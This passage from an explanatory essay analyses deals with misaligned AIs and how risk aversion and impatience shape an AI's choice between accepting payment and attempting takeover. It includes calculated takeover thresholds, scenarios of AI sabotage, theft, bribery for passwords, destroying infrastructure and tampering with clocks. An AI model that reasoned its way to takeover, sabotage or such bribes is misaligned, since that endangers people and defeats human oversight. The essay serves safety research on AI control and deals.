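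These tests used imaginary money. In earlier experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that risk aversion learned from small gambles partly carried over to astronomically large ones, but those gambles were hypothetical too. Nobody can safely test whether a model would choose a small payment over a real chance to take over the world.

### Deals with AIs that expect to lose

Even an AI with linear values may accept a small share if its alternatives are bad. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, considers misaligned AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect more capable AIs, probably with different goals, to replace it. It could try to make its successor share its values, but its developers failed to make it share theirs, despite having far more freedom to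 work on the problem.

Suppose the AI has a 0.5% chance of taking over and humans offer it 1% of future resources. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that they will keep their promise, the offer is worth 0.6% of future resources to it, so it should accept. Humans might gain much more. In exchange for that 1%, they could get evidence that reduces the chance of a later takeover from 30% to 10%.

In return for payment, the AI could reveal its own misalignment, report security holes or stop sabotaging research. An AI can't sign a contract, so a foundation could hold its money and represent its interests. AIs with satiable values, which gain little from more resources beyond some point, would be even cheaper to pay. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* called the case for deals with such AIs extremely strong, because buying one off would take a tiny fraction of the future's resources.

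Humans and an AI may both want a deal and still fail to make one. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a bargaining model from the study of human wars. Suppose the two sides are fighting over 100 units of resources, the AI has a 30% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. The AI expects 20 units from war and humans expect 60, so any peaceful split that gives the AI between 20 and 40 is better for both. Goldstein expects peace to fail if the sides disagree about who would win, or if their relative power is changing so fast that neither can trust the other to keep to the split.

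Slower growth could make the second problem less severe. If the AI spends heavily, humans have less reason to attack before it gets stronger. But if the aligned side is growing faster, the AI's chance of winning may be highest now. An AI with many urges and one patient goal might see that it is falling behind and fight early to serve that goal.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, by Pan (2026), adds some practical obstacles. A company can't promise a share of distant galaxies on behalf of all future people. AI progress might also be so fast that developers go almost directly from AIs they can easily control to AIs they can't afford to pay. Still, Pan thinks the problem of making credible promises is easier to solve than earlier writers on deals, including Lukas Finnveden, suggested. One solution is to prefer deals that both sides can complete soon.

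Pan doesn't think an AI needs consistent values to make a simple deal. The AI only has to behave better when humans offer payment, and to notice whether they pay. An AI driven by a jumble of habits could meet those conditions. But the habits may have developed together with its skills, so working for an unfamiliar payment could make it less competent.

### What impatience changes

An impatient AI may not fight for control that would benefit it only later. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns the same reward every period until humans shut it down. The AI can take over at any time and never face shutdown again. Takeover always succeeds in this model, but the AI gives up one period's reward and may suffer further losses.

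Suppose there is a 1% chance of shutdown each period. If the AI values next period's reward at 99% of this period's, cooperation is worth about 50 rewards and takeover 99, so it takes over unless further losses from takeover exceed about 49 rewards. If it values next period's reward at only half of this period's, cooperation is worth about 2 rewards and takeover 1, so it cooperates. With no further losses, Saklakov's formulas imply that the AI takes over only if its discount rate per period is below the square root of the chance of shutdown. That threshold is 10% here.

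In this model, a takeover always succeeds and gives the AI safety but no extra resources. The next table includes the risk of failure and the resources gained. It shows the lowest chance of success at which an AI with linear values would attempt a takeover to get all resources rather than accept 1% of them today, assuming it fully trusts the offer.

| Yearly discount rate | Victory takes 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
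|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 7.6% | 58% |
| 100% | 2% | 32% | Never fights |

Impatience makes the AI much more peaceful if victory is slow, but has little effect if victory takes a year, and a very capable AI might need only weeks.

The figures also assume that humans pay the AI immediately. If they pay only when the AI would have won, the discounting cancels out and every threshold returns to 1%. An AI that discounts at 50% a year and could win in one year, but would be paid after five, fights at any chance of success above 0.2%.

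Many proposed deals delay payment. Redwood Research expects to keep most of an early AI's payment in escrow until the world is stable and people can check what the AI did, and notes that this suits AIs without high discount rates. Forethought suggests delayed payment for work that is hard to evaluate, such as alignment research. In its example, the $394 becomes about $633 if the AI waits five years and discounts at 10% a year. At 50% a year, it becomes about $3,000, which is still cheap. An impatient AI with linear values would demand a far larger increase, since its price starts as a share of the universe.

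Humans could instead let an impatient AI consume something now. Pan expects that payments that give an AI little long-term influence will appeal mostly to AIs whose goals are short-term and don't depend much on scale. Paying immediately works when people can check at once what the AI provides in return, such as a demonstration of misalignment. It works less well for a promise not to rebel next year, because the AI could consume its payment and then rebel anyway.

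### Theft, damage and bribes

Impatience also makes distant punishment a weak deterrent. Suppose an AI earns a tonne of paperclips a year in wages and could steal three tonnes today, but humans would stop paying it from next year on. At a discount rate of 10%, its future wages are worth 10 tonnes today, so it wouldn't steal, but at 50% they are worth only two tonnes, so it would. If humans wouldn't discover the theft for another three years, the AI with the 50% rate would steal even if it could take only 1.5 tonnes.

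The same problem affects trade with an AI that is too strong to punish. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that is stronger than humans and chooses between trading with them and stealing from them. The paper argues that catastrophe is not inevitable, since economists have found cooperation without a government in many settings. But people cooperate without enforcement partly because they want to keep trading, and an AI that doesn't care about next year's trade lacks that reason.

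An impatient AI may also destroy things that a patient one would keep. Suppose an AI seizes a human-owned power station made of 1,000 tonnes of steel. It could melt the station down to make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips now, or use the electricity to make 100 tonnes a year. At a discount rate of 5%, running the station forever is worth 2,000 tonnes to the AI, so it keeps the station. At 20%, running it is worth only 500 tonnes, so the AI melts it down. Even if humans soon recovered control, they would have lost their electricity. An AI that destroyed farms or hospitals for the same reason could kill many people without ruling the world.

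Other misaligned AIs could exploit the same impatience. A patient AI might offer an impatient one computing power today in return for a password, while the developer offers a larger payment in five years. Forethought argues that risk-averse AIs would usually trust their developers' offers more than an outsider's, but that trust helps only if the developers also pay promptly. Mallen says the risk of such bribes is another reason to meet easily satisfied preferences before somebody else does.

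On the other hand, an impatient AI would be less likely to behave well for years while waiting for the perfect opportunity. It might act early and fail, which would warn people while AIs were still weak. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Risk-averse AIs* suggests that takeover attempts that are unlikely to succeed might be good for humanity for this reason, whereas cautious AIs might do nothing, or take deals, until later AIs take over. In Forethought's newsletter, one reply to a similar objection is that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment could provide the same warning without the damage. That would be safer, but governments might ignore it more easily than an actual attack.

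Some designs would rely on extreme impatience. Salamon describes an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, because escaping would take several seconds. But time is hard to define for such an AI. If it measures time by a clock, it may tamper with the clock. Mallen warns that short-term preferences may not last through a long deployment, so an AI that starts out harmlessly impatient could later develop goals that give it a reason to plan.

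### What peace does to growth

If a deal with an AI prevents a war, the deal's effect on relative growth depends on whether the AI spends or reinvests the payment. Suppose the aligned side saves 80% of its income, has a 10% alignment tax, and gives the AI 1% of all resources. If the AI spends the whole payment at once, the aligned side stays 1% smaller than it would have been and the AI never grows. If the AI reinvests everything, it owns about 7% of all resources by the time its holdings have doubled ten times, and about 33% after 20 doublings. It is therefore much safer to pay an AI in things it can only consume than in factories or shares, if the AI will accept them.

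Regular wages cost the aligned side more than a single gift. If it pays the AI 1% of its income every year out of its savings, it ends up about 6% smaller after ten doublings and 24% smaller after 44. The wages would still be worth paying if they prevented a 30% chance of losing everything.

The wages could be far lower for the risk-averse AIs that Forethought describes. A wage of ten cents a day would be about 0.1% of what leading developers charged in 2026 for the same amount of AI work. Forethought suggests paying up to thousands of times more, partly as a margin for error and partly because the AIs might deserve it. But paying a thousand times more would equal the entire price of the work, which would be a serious alignment tax.

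A satisfied AI also leaves land, energy and star systems for others to claim. If people and their aligned AIs claim them, they grow faster than they would have against an AI that only accumulates. But a misaligned AI that is less easily satisfied could also claim them, and the deal with the first AI would not stop it.
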